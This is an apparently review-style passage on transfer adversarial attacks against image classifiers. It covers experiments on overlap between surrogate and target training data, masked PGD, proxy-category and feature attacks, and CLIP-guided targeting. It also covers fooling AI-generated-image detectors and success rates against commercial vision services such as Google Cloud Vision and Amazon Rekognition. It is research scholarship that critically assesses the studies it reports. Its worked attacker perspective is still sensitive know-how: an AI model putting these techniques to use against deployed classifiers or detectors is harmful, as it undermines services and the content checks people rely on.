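When the features were unrelated, networks with different random starting values arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features came in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data fixed the order of all the features, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Real photographs also have strong regularities. For example, fur, ears and whiskers tend to appear together. These regularities may lead separately trained classifiers to similar arrangements. However, the toy networks differed in their random starting values, so the 98% does not measure what happens when an attacker trains on different images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and ResNet-18 which suggest that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples.

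### Changing the overlap in steps

Richards and colleagues measured how transfer changes as the surrogate and the target share more images and more categories. They used four public collections. Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 have ten categories each. CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet have 100 each. The procedure was as follows:

1. Give each model half of the categories, for example 50 of the 100 in CIFAR-100, and vary how many of them the two models share.
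2. Within the shared categories, let the models share 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training images.
3. Train both models from scratch with the same architecture.
4. Alter test images from the shared categories, using the surrogate and projected gradient descent (PGD). This is the many-step gradient attack, with the perturbation cut back to the budget whenever it grows too large.
5. Give the altered images to the target and record how much accuracy it loses.
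6. Repeat everything five times with new random choices of categories and images, and average the results.

The target and the attacker's model each trained on half of the original images. These halves ranged from completely separate, together covering the whole collection, to identical. Because the target always had the same amount of training data, the size of its training set could not explain any difference in attack success. For CIFAR-100 alone, five rounds of 25 combinations required 250 trained models.

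The researchers defined success as lost accuracy:

$$\text{success} = \text{accuracy on original images} - \text{accuracy on altered images}$$

Suppose a target labels 60% of the original images correctly and 25% of the altered ones. The attack's success is 35 percentage points if measured as the drop in accuracy, but 58% in studies that count only the images the target labeled correctly before they were altered.

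Richards and colleagues then calculated the correlation between success and each of the two kinds of sharing. A correlation of 1 means success rises in a straight line as the models share more, −1 means it falls in a straight line, and 0 means no straight-line relation.

| Collection | Categories | Correlation with shared categories | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
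| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

The table has negative values for CIFAR-10, where success tended to be higher when the models shared fewer images, and for CIFAR-100, where it tended to be higher when they shared fewer categories. An attacker would expect every value to be positive. Some individual results were also odd. On Mini-ImageNet, for example, success reached 35 points when the models shared half of the categories and three-quarters of the images, more than in any neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

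Shared images had a strong positive correlation with attack success on both larger collections. On Mini-ImageNet, the squared correlation shows that a straight-line fit accounts for 68% of the variation in success for shared images and 5% for shared categories. An attacker can't use these figures to work out how much extra shared images would raise success, because a small but steady gain can also produce a high correlation.

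Training time might explain part of the difference between the small and large collections. The models trained for 10 passes over Fashion-MNIST and 20 over CIFAR-10, but 200 each over CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. More passes give a model more opportunity to learn details of individual pictures, which could make shared pictures more useful to an attacker. The researchers did not test this, and the collections also differ in number of categories and pictures per category.

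The percentages of shared images apply only to the shared categories. Suppose each model is trained on 50 categories of equal size, the two models share five of them, and all the training images in those five are the same. This counts as 100% shared images, but only 10% of each model's training set overlaps. Some of the results for "complete" sharing therefore come from models with mostly different training images.

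### Why few shared categories make success hard to predict

When the two models shared few categories, success varied widely among the five runs on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. The researchers tested the attack only on shared categories, which probably explains some of this variation. With two shared categories, the result depended heavily on which two they had drawn.

Suppose success varies across categories with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard deviation of the average would be about 3 points over 50 randomly chosen categories ($20/\sqrt{50}$), but about 14 points over two ($20/\sqrt{2}$). If the expected success were 30 points, an attacker with two shared categories would get less than 16 points about one time in six.

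Success also depends on which other categories the target has. An untargeted attack usually pushes a picture towards whichever wrong answer is easiest to reach on the surrogate. For a photograph of a terrier, that may be another breed of dog. If the target has no category for that breed, the attack may not change its answer.

An attacker with only one attempt can't rely on the average success rate and has to plan for a worse result. A service that doesn't disclose its training images or its full list of labels therefore makes an attack harder to plan, even if it doesn't make the average attack much weaker.

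### The masked attack and its lower bound

Richards and colleagues designed a version of PGD that relies less on any one wrong category. They call it masked PGD. Before each gradient calculation, it sets a random subset of the surrogate's category scores to zero, as if the surrogate had never learned those categories. It then averages the perturbations from many such subsets. With $M_j$ for the random mask, $S$ for the surrogate's category scores and $\alpha$ for the step size, one round looks roughly like this:

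$$\delta_j = \delta_{j-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(M_j \cdot S(x+\delta_{j-1}),\, y)\big)$$

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathrm{clip}(\delta_j, -\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

In the terrier example, some masks remove the other dog breeds, so the perturbation has to move the picture away from "terrier" in ways that also work without those breeds. The average keeps the changes that help under many sets of categories, so it should depend less on which categories the target has.

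The method takes a lot of computation. The researchers used 250 steps with 100 masks each, which makes 25,000 gradient calculations, although their paper gives the total as 250,000. With this method, the number of shared categories almost stopped affecting success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success rose fairly smoothly with the proportion of images in common.

Richards and colleagues conclude that an attacker can easily estimate the worst case. The attacker splits their own collection into two halves with no shared images and few shared categories, trains a surrogate on one half and a practice target on the other, and runs the masked attack. Every other combination in the experiments gave higher success, so they call the result a reliable lower bound on success against the real target.

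The bound is a pattern in their measurements, and they do not prove that success has to rise with overlap. A guarantee would need that proof for every target the attacker might meet. The measured values are averages over five runs, so a single attack can fall below them even in the same experiment, and an attacker with one attempt would need to know by how much.

A larger problem is that both halves come from the same collection, so their distributions match even when they share no images. Suppose an attacker splits a collection of holiday photographs and measures a success of 20 points on the practice target. If the company trained on studio photographs of products, the real success could be 5 points, and the attacker could not learn this from the experiment. The estimate describes the worst case for targets trained on data like the attacker's, and an attacker who does not know the company's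 data cannot tell whether its model is one of those targets.

There is even less evidence for full ImageNet. Richards and colleagues ran each combination once, with 2, 50 or 100 shared categories, and saw the same general pattern with more variation. One run per combination is not enough to separate the effect of overlap from a lucky choice of categories, but they estimated that a complete study with repeated runs would take about 40,000 hours on a graphics processor.

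### The size of the perturbation

Richards and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.3, but they do not state the scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this limit would be about 77 of the 255 steps between black and white, almost five times the common limit of 16/255, and changes that large would be plainly visible.

The budget of 0.3 may have been measured on a different scale. Developers often standardise pixel values before training by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. For ImageNet photographs that deviation is about 0.225, so 0.3 on the standardised scale would be about 17/255 on the ordinary one. How impressive the success rates are depends heavily on which scale was used, and this is unclear from the paper.

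Under the first reading, part of the lost accuracy could simply come from damage to the picture. Szegedy and colleagues checked for this by adding random noise of the same size, but Richards and colleagues report no such test. Their comparisons between levels of overlap are still informative because they used the same perturbation budget throughout, but their absolute success rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve with changes too small to notice.

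### Hardened targets and hardened surrogates

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Richards and colleagues hardened both the surrogate and the target this way and repeated the Mini-ImageNet experiment. The hardened target's accuracy under attack was up to 5.9 percentage points lower than the ordinary target's. The defence did most harm when the models shared few categories, while the share of images they had in common made almost no difference. Richards and colleagues suggest that a hardened model learns to resist attacks that can be generated from its own data, but not attacks from a surrogate that has learned other categories.

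They also report that attack success was lower overall with hardened models. Both findings can be true, because success is measured as the drop in accuracy under attack, and hardening usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Suppose an ordinary target falls from 60% to 35% under attack, and a hardened one from 48% to 30%. The hardened target is 5 points less accurate under attack, but it lost only 18 points to the attack, while the ordinary one lost 25. Some of the 5.9 points may therefore be accuracy that hardening normally removes even without an attack.

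The hardened surrogate may explain another part. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) built ordinary and hardened versions of 36 architectures and tested some of them against each other. They altered 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16/255 and measured the target's remaining accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
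| Ordinary surrogate | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Hardened surrogate | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Awad and colleagues found that hardened targets kept more accuracy than ordinary ones against an ordinary surrogate. When both models were hardened, as they were in the experiment by Richards and colleagues, the target kept only 13.16%. Awad and colleagues did not split the training data or give the models different categories, so a hardened surrogate can make a hardened target look weak without any mismatch in the data. This effect does not explain why Richards and colleagues found more harm with fewer shared categories, so their own explanation may still be partly right.

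The first column gives the more useful comparison for an attacker: switching to a hardened surrogate lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by about 6 points. Awad and colleagues attribute the advantage to the image features the models respond to. In an ostrich picture, a hardened network responded mostly to the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responded to feathers and patches of background. An attack on the bird's shape is more likely to affect another network that has learned to recognise ostriches.

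*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already argued that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, and used this connection to make targeted attacks that transferred well. Li and colleagues found that robust features remained useful across training methods, while fragile ones did not. These results make a hardened surrogate a sensible choice for an attacker who does not know the target's training images, because the shape of an ostrich varies less between photo collections than the background does. None of these three studies tested that choice on models with separate training images.

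### Detectors with an unknown training source

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the training images and the design of the model separately. They studied detectors that decide whether a picture is a photograph or was made by an image generator. These detectors pass the picture through a generative model, or part of one, and measure how closely the output matches the input. The match is usually closer for generated pictures than for photographs.

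The researchers combined three detection methods with four image generators, which gave them 12 detectors. For each generator, they prepared 40,000 generated pictures and 40,000 photographs for training. They then attacked the detectors with a budget of 8/255 in four situations:

- **Everything known:** accuracy fell to nearly 0%.
- **Training source unknown:** the attacker used the right detection method but pictures from another generator. The attack still worked in almost every case.
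- **Method unknown:** the attacker had the right training pictures but another detection method. The attack again worked against all three methods.
- **Both unknown:** average accuracy fell to between 49.3% and 52.0%, depending on the pair of methods. The averages include some pairs that happened to share a generator.

Under attack, a detector tended to give every picture the same label. Because the test had equal numbers of real and generated pictures, this produced an accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing would give.

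This result is less useful to an attacker who wants a generated picture to pass as a photograph. That attacker needs the detector to label everything "real", and whether it does depends on the detector. When Jiang and colleagues fed in pure noise, one detector labelled all of it "fake", while every version of another method labelled all of it "real". If altered pictures have the same effect, as the researchers argue, an attacker who knows nothing about the target can make it useless but cannot choose which mistake it makes.

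Image damage alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. With random noise under the same budget, two of the methods were still about 85% and 75% accurate on images from the generator FLUX. The transferred attacks reduced both to about 50%.

The attacker had more in common with the target than the term "unknown training source" implies. All the photographs came from ImageNet, so only the generated half of the training data came from a different source. Jiang and colleagues also used ImageNet's category names as prompts for the generators, which gave the generated pictures similar subjects. One of the three methods, AEROBLADE, compares the reconstruction error with a threshold instead of training a classifier, so new training pictures can change the threshold but not the features that the attack disturbs.

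## Attacks when the attacker and the service use different categories

A targeted attack needs a surrogate whose categories include the wrong label the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker wants a service to label a photograph of a boat "spider", but the surrogate has no spider category. The surrogate then has no score for "spider", so the attacker can't compute a loss for that label or follow its gradient. If the two models share some categories, the attacker can target one of those instead. Otherwise, the attacker could collect pictures of spiders and train a new surrogate, but might have to do so again for every new label, and a general service has thousands.

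### Finding a proxy

Inkawhich and colleagues get around the missing category with a proxy, a category that the surrogate does have and whose pictures the target tends to mistake for the chosen one. Their method has five steps:

1. Take unaltered pictures from each of the surrogate's categories and send them to the target.
2. Store the label the target gives each picture. The scores are not needed.
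3. Count the answers in a table, called the class correspondence matrix, with the surrogate's categories on one side and the target's on the other.
4. For the chosen wrong answer, find the surrogate category whose pictures most often received that label. This is the proxy.
5. Use the surrogate to push a new picture towards the proxy, then send the result to the target.

If the attacker sends $n_i$ pictures from surrogate category $i$, the entry for target category $j$ is the share of them that the target $V$ labels $j$:

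$$C_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of pictures from } i \text{ with } V(x) = j}{n_i}$$

If the target labels 60 out of 100 beetle pictures "spider", the entry is 0.6 and "beetle" is a promising proxy for "spider".

The table is informative because an ordinary classifier has to pick one of its own labels, even for a picture of something it never learned. Most of the matches were ones a person might guess, so an attacker could sometimes skip the queries. For example, beetles and spiders both have hard outer skeletons and thin jointed legs, and lizards and snakes have similar scales. The matches also changed little between target architectures, so an attacker could reuse the table if a company changed its network but kept its data.

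### Aiming at the output or at the features

Inkawhich and colleagues compared two ways of pushing a picture towards the proxy, which is written here as $c$. The output attack lowers the surrogate's loss for the proxy, as an ordinary targeted attack would for the chosen answer:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \ell(S(x+\delta),\, c)$$

The feature attack works on the surrogate's internal layers. For each of several layers, the researchers trained a small extra classifier that estimates, from that layer's features alone, how likely the picture is to belong to the proxy category. With $K$ for the set of layers, $S_k$ for the features at layer $k$ and $p_k$ for the extra classifier's estimate, the attack solves

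$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\left[p_k\big(c \mid S_k(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\, \frac{\|S_k(x+\delta)-S_k(x)\|_2}{\|S_k(x)\|_2}\right]$$

The first term makes the picture's features more like the proxy's, and the second moves them away from the original picture's. The weight $\eta$ was 0.00001 or less, so the second term probably had little influence.

The researchers expected the feature attack to transfer better than the output attack. The output attack changes a picture just enough to cross a boundary between the surrogate's categories, and a target with different categories doesn't have that boundary. But both models may have learned to recognise features such as scales, wheels or jointed legs, which the feature attack can target.

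### Results with separate categories

For the first two tests, Inkawhich and colleagues built 30 broad categories from ImageNet, each combining five original ones, and gave 15 to the surrogates and 15 to the targets. In the easier split, the surrogates' categories were related to the targets'. For example, the surrogates learned house cats, hounds and spaniels, while the targets learned big cats, terriers and retrievers. In the harder split, the surrogates learned all the dog categories, while the targets learned all the cat and road vehicle categories.

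In the third test, the researchers used ImageNet surrogates to attack models trained on Places365, a public collection of scene images in 365 categories. About ten of those categories are also in ImageNet.

The budget was 16/255 throughout. The attacker computed each perturbation on two surrogates at once, or three for Places365, and used only pictures that the target had labelled correctly. In the table, "error" is the share of altered pictures that the target mislabelled, and "hit" is the share that it gave the chosen label. The figures are averages over six target architectures for the ImageNet splits and three for Places365.

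| Test | Chosen category | Proxy | Output attack, error / hit | Feature attack, error / hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier split | Any dog | Spaniel | 27.6% / 13.8% | 75.4% / 69.2% |
| Easier split | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 26.3% / 6.2% | 75.8% / 65.3% |
| Easier split | Beetle | Spider | 24.5% / 2.5% | 45.9% / 5.7% |
| Easier split | Large vehicle | Boat | 25.2% / 1.1% | 59.9% / 2.1% |
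| Harder split | Large vehicle | Train | 29.5% / 8.1% | 60.8% / 44.8% |
| Harder split | Spider | Insect | 28.2% / 7.0% | 55.7% / 44.4% |
| Places365 | Campsite | Mountain tent | 56.0% / 2.0% | 88.9% / 59.5% |
| Places365 | Hot spring | Geyser | 53.2% / 0.1% | 83.7% / 6.6% |

The feature attack did much better than the output attack. Its hit rate across all tested pairs averaged about 33% in the easier split and 21% in the harder one, where the attacker and target had less in common. The best result, for dogs, is slightly inflated because either of the target's two dog categories counted as a hit.

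The Places365 test shows roughly how much a missing label lowers the attacker's success rate. Eight of the 20 pairs had the same label on both sides, such as "carousel", and the feature attack hit those 44% of the time on average. For the 12 pairs that needed a proxy, the average was 26%. The output attack almost always failed even when the labels matched, with hit rates of at most 8.9%, so missing labels were not the main reason it failed.

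### Why a strong match often failed

Inkawhich and colleagues had chosen all of these pairs because they matched strongly in the table, yet the feature attack's hit rate was below 25% for four of the 11 pairs in the easier split. With boats as the proxy for large vehicles, the attack caused errors but did not move the pictures towards vehicles. The target answered "large vehicle" only 2.1% of the time, compared with about 4.3% if its wrong answers had been spread evenly over its 14 other labels.

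This is likely because the table describes the target's answers to whole, unaltered photographs. A target trained on crabs, snakes, clothing and trucks may label a boat "large vehicle" because no other category fits better. The attack adds only the features that the surrogates use to distinguish boats from their other categories, and these might be sails or water. Neither would make a picture look more like a truck. In the harder split, trains worked far better than boats as a proxy for the same category, perhaps because they share more visible parts with trucks.

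The researchers conclude that a strong match is not enough for an attack to succeed. They also suppose it is necessary, but they did not test weakly matched pairs.

Success also depended on details that an attacker might not know or control. With turtles as the proxy for crabs, the hit rate was 10.8% on one target architecture and 49.1% on another. With lizards as the proxy for snakes, it was 84% for pictures of monkeys and 32% for pictures of clothing. An attacker could choose a favourable picture unless they needed a particular photograph to be misread.

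### What the tests leave open

The averages are optimistic because the researchers selected which category pairs to test. They aimed at nine of the target's 15 categories in the easier split and seven in the harder one. The easier split left out butterflies and computers, for example, because no surrogate category matched them strongly enough. For Places365, they chose 20 of the 365 categories. An attacker who can accept whichever label is easiest to reach is in a similar position to the researchers, but one who needs a specific label may have no usable proxy.

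The ImageNet splits also separate the categories more thoroughly than the data. Both sides learned from ImageNet photographs, so their pictures had the same style and were gathered in the same way. Places365 is a separate collection, so the result for campsites is better evidence about an attacker who lacks the service's data.

The researchers assume a small number of queries to build the table, but for Places365 they sent all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set through a target. At the prices Mathew paid to collect Google's labels, that would cost roughly a hundred dollars or less. The pictures are unaltered and the attacker needs to send them only once, so they should attract less notice than thousands of slightly different copies of one image.

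Inkawhich and colleagues did not attack a commercial service. A service with thousands of labels would offer more possible proxies, but it would also have more labels that an altered picture could receive instead of the intended one. An experimenter would also have to decide which of several returned labels count as a success.

### Adding queries after the transfer

The researchers also used the transfer attack as the start of a query attack. After ten steps on the surrogates, they estimated the target's own gradient from its answers and continued for up to 5,000 queries. They tested eight pairs from the two ImageNet splits, including these four:

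| Chosen category and proxy | Queries only, after 1,000 | Feature attack, no gradient queries | Feature attack plus 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake, lizard | 41% | 56% | 86% |
| Large vehicle, small vehicle | 17% | 65% | 88% |
| Mustelids, monkey | 30% | 24% | 81% |
| House cat, spaniel | 43% | 22% | 76% |

A surrogate without the chosen category can therefore still save an attacker many queries. Even the weak output attack helped, raising the success rate for snakes after 1,000 queries from 41% to 61%. But the feature attack alone had already succeeded at least 22% of the time for each of the eight pairs. The researchers did not include a pair that had failed, such as boats for large vehicles, so it is unclear whether queries can make the attack work when the proxy is bad. Estimating a gradient also normally requires the target's scores, while the correspondence table requires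 only its labels.

### Untargeted attacks trained on unrelated images

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer does not need a proxy. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator, a network that takes a picture and returns an altered version of it. A fixed surrogate guides the training. If $G_\theta$ is the generator, $x'$ its output after clipping to the budget and $y$ the category, the training objective is

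$$\max_\theta\ \ell\big(S(x') - S(x),\, y\big)$$

This rewards the generator for making the surrogate's score for $y$ lower on the altered picture than on the original. The training pictures need no labels, and the trained generator can alter any new picture in one pass.

Naseer and colleagues report that generators trained on paintings, comics or medical images fooled ImageNet classifiers up to about 99% of the time at a perturbation budget of 10/255. However, the surrogates and targets were both trained on ImageNet, and only the generator's training images were unrelated to it. The highest rates also occurred when the surrogate and target were very similar networks. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and paintings as the generator's training images, the attack changed 99% of VGG-19's predictions but only 48% of ResNet-152's.

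In a much harder test, the researchers used CheXNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. The table gives the share of answers that changed at a budget of 16/255.

| Source of the perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 33.8% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 62.1% | 34.5% | 31.8% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 66.5% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
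| Generator trained on comics | 67.8% | 51.8% | 50.4% |

The attack clearly did better than noise, though with X-rays on both sides the gain was under 10 percentage points for two of the three targets. The success rates of 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion come from a perturbation budget of 32/255, at which noise alone changed between 40% and 61% of the answers. Medical classifiers often start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and if CheXNet did too, even this surrogate was not entirely separate from the targets.

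Later work suggests that the surrogate usually matters more than the pictures the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO, another collection of everyday photographs, lowered average success only from 69.2% to 65.4%. X-rays differ much more from everyday photographs, which may be why they did worse than comics in the CheXNet test. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) trained the surrogates themselves on unrelated, unlabelled pictures and found that attacks from surrogates trained on paintings transferred particularly well to ImageNet models.

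Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, studied a more realistic situation, in which the attacker has everything related to ImageNet and knows nothing about the target's task. Their generator makes the surrogate's middle-layer features for the altered picture as unlike the original ones as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \cos\big(S_k(x'),\, S_k(x)\big)$$

Middle layers tend to respond to general patterns that other networks also learn, while the last layer is tied to the surrogate's own categories. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 10/255, accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 fell from 74% to 22%. Average accuracy fell from 91% to 51% on classifiers for species of bird and models of car and aircraft. It fell only from 96% to 90% on photographs of house numbers, which look little like ImageNet. The surrogate did not need to share the target's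 categories, but the attack worked better when the target's pictures resembled the surrogate's training pictures.

Zhang and colleagues improved the attack on birds, cars and aircraft by concentrating on the parts of a picture to which many of the surrogate's features respond, which reduced average accuracy to 41%. Later papers, such as *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024), have kept using these three tasks. *NAT* (2025) reports 40.9% accuracy after a single attempt, against 50.9% for Zhang and colleagues' basic attack and 70.7% for Naseer and colleagues' attack. Because Zhang and colleagues' improved version had already reached 41%, progress since 2022 may be smaller than that comparison suggests. Letting the attacker try ten different alterations of each picture had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy to 18%.

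The 2019 method also performs well when the surrogate and target are both trained on ImageNet. In a 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it was one of the two strongest generator attacks on standard convolutional networks.

### Describing the chosen category with pictures or words

Targeted attacks have moved away from using a single surrogate category to stand in for the service's category. An "alarm clock" could correspond to ImageNet's analog, digital or wall clock, and "batteries" to none of its categories. *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (2022) represents such a category as a mixture of surrogate categories. The attacker runs sample pictures of it through the surrogate and averages the predicted probabilities, which might give 50% wall clock, 30% analog clock and the rest spread over other objects. This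 requires a few pictures from the target model's domain but no queries to the model.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, gave a generator a picture of the chosen object as a second input. They trained it on 200 ImageNet categories and tested it with the other 800 as targets. Average success on the other networks was between about 5% and 13%, depending on the surrogate. The surrogates had learned all 800 of those categories, although the generator had never seen them.

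Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, call this kind of shared knowledge data leakage and find it in several earlier attacks, including the targeted version of Naseer and colleagues' method. Their own generator matches the altered picture's middle-layer features to those of a picture of the chosen category. They trained it only on ImageNet and aimed it at categories from other collections, with a budget of 16/255:

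| Target's task | Categories | Success, range over surrogates and targets |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, cars and aircraft | 100 to 200 each | 4.8% to 21.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.9% to 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.0% to 13.1% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 5.8% to 6.7% |
| House numbers | 10 | 15.7% to 19.3% |

With ten categories, chance is about 10%, so the generator barely worked on CIFAR-10 and failed on STL-10. The results for birds, cars and aircraft are well above chance, which is 1% or less, and higher than those of the generator by Sun and colleagues, which scored below 2% on the same tasks. They are still much lower than the best rates from Inkawhich and colleagues, but they are averages over every category, including those with no good match in ImageNet.

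Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, name the chosen category in words. Their surrogate is CLIP, a public model that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to a picture and a phrase that fit each other. If $E_I$ converts pictures and $E_T$ converts phrases, the attack makes the change in the picture point the same way as the change in the words:

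$$E_I(x+\delta) - E_I(x) \quad \text{towards} \quad E_T(t) - E_T(y)$$

The attack that Xu and colleagues tested also pushes the picture away from the target model's other labels, and it finds one perturbation that works on many pictures. For the test on ImageNet models, they computed the perturbation on pictures from a larger collection after removing every category the target models use. On average, the models gave 67% of the altered pictures the chosen label, "hen", at a perturbation budget of 32/255, twice the one Inkawhich and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10, reducing the budget from 32/255 to 16/255 lowered success from 96% to 71%.

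With this approach, a category missing from the surrogate matters much less, as long as CLIP recognizes the label. When it does not, the attacker can instead use as few as four pictures per category. But Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target's complete list of labels. Amazon publishes that list for Rekognition, but an attacker targeting Google's label detection would have to work with an incomplete one.

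## Transfer attacks measured on commercial image services

Richards and colleagues and Inkawhich and colleagues trained or chose both models, so they knew what their simulated attackers lacked. Nobody outside the company knows that about a commercial service, and researchers can only send it altered pictures and read the answers. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study of this kind, and it tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and the image services of Baidu and Alibaba. Its success rates are out of date because the companies have since changed their models, but it is still the most detailed account of how laboratory findings hold up on a real service.

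### 36,000 altered pictures on four services

The main experiment used ordinary photographs of objects:

1. Take ten ImageNet categories with about 500 pictures each, and train surrogates on 80% of them.
2. Vary the surrogates. Most were ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers, with or without pretraining on the whole of ImageNet. Each learned from ordinary pictures, from randomly rotated and recoloured copies, or from adversarial examples.
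3. Alter 200 pictures, 20 from each category, with nine different attacks on every surrogate. Together with a few Inception and VGG surrogates, this made 180 combinations and 36,000 altered pictures.
4. Send the pictures to the services and compare the returned labels with the correct category.

The noise budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26/255. Mao and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and concede that people can see some of the noise at that level.

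The researchers counted two kinds of success. A service misclassified a picture if it no longer returned an acceptable label for the correct category. It matched the surrogate if it returned a label for the same wrong category that the surrogate had assigned to the altered picture. The averages below cover the 162 combinations with a ResNet surrogate.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched the surrogate's wrong answer |
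|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

An attacker would get these rates by choosing a surrogate and an attack at random, and a better choice raises them a lot. Mao and colleagues fitted a linear regression to estimate how many percentage points each service, attack and surrogate adds to the success rate. In a separate fit for VGG surrogates, adding the estimates for VGG-16 and the fast gradient sign method gives predicted misclassification rates of about 45% on Google, 42% on Baidu, 30% on Alibaba and 29% on Amazon. The fit treats the effects as independent, so the true rates for that pair could differ.

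The researchers also attacked the services' gender classification of faces, which Google did not offer. Average success ranged from 2.8%, for women whom Amazon labelled as men, to 11.7%, for men whom Baidu labelled as women.

### Scoring a picture of a baseball

An ImageNet classifier gives one label from a fixed list, and that label is either right or wrong, whereas a commercial service returns several labels from its own list. For an unaltered photograph of a baseball, Rekognition returned "Sports" with a score of 91.7%, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. All three are correct, but a test that used only the top label would record an error before any attack.

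Mao and colleagues therefore made a list of acceptable labels for each category and each service. They looked through everything the service had returned for the unaltered pictures and picked the relevant labels by hand. They also ignored labels with low scores. If $L_c$ is the list for category $c$, $R$ the service's response and $\tau$ the threshold, the response counts as correct when

$$\text{some label } l \text{ with score } s \text{ in } R \text{ satisfies } l \in L_c \text{ and } s > \tau$$

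The threshold was 50% for Amazon and Google, which mostly return high scores, and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, which give many labels low scores.

With a threshold of 50%, the unaltered baseball passes whether the list contains only "Baseball" or also "Sports". After an attack, the choice of list can decide the result. The responses in this table are invented to show how:

| Response to the altered baseball | Only "Baseball" accepted | "Baseball" or "Sports" accepted | Top label changed |
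|---|---|---|---|
| Sports 90%, Sphere 85%, Baseball 45% | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Sphere 90%, Sports 88%, Baseball 79% | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Sphere 86%, Sports 60% | Success | Failure | Success |
| Egg 80%, Food 72% | Success | Success | Success |

In the first row, lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would turn the success under the narrow list into a failure, because "Baseball" would count again.

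Some of the lists did include broad labels, such as "sports" for baseballs, an example Mao and colleagues give. A list that is too broad makes attacks look weaker, because the service can stop returning the specific label and still be counted as correct, while one that is too narrow makes them look stronger. The right list depends on the customer. The result in the third row doesn't affect someone who sorts sports pictures from holiday pictures, but someone searching an archive for baseballs would no longer find the picture.

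A change of the top label is a weaker criterion for success, because small changes in closely matched scores can cause it and the service may still have recognised the object. In the second row, "Sphere" now leads "Sports" by two points, but the score for "Baseball" is unchanged. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, nevertheless count an attack on Google's or Baidu's service as successful when the label differs from the original picture's.

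The matching rate also needs careful interpretation, as Alibaba's averages show. The service matched the surrogate's wrong answer on 9.7% of pictures but misclassified only 6.4%, so in at least a third of the matches, the response still contained a correct label. An attacker who wants a picture of a gun to pass as a toy would gain little if the service returned both labels. Some matches may also not be caused by the attack, if the unaltered picture already had a label that fitted both categories.

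### Errors on unaltered pictures

Mao and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by dividing the number of misclassified pictures by the number they sent. This counts a picture as a success even if the service also misclassified it before the attack. The effect on the success rate depends on how often the service misclassifies unaltered pictures.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested nine transfer attacks on the tagging services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. They report accuracy on unaltered pictures beside accuracy under attack, which makes the problem easy to see. Their own attack, GGS, averages the surrogate's gradient over several nearby versions of the picture at each step, using each gradient to choose the next version.

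Let $a$ be the accuracy on unaltered pictures and $b$ the accuracy on altered ones. The plain error rate is $1-b$. If the service also misreads the altered version of every picture it had misread before, the share of correct answers that the attack destroyed is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

The last two columns follow from the accuracies that Niu and colleagues report for GGS.

| Service | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Error rate, altered | Correct answers destroyed |
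|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 15.7% | 84.3% | 81% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 13.9% | 86.1% | 70% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 10.9% | 89.1% | 78% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 21.7% | 78.3% | 66% |

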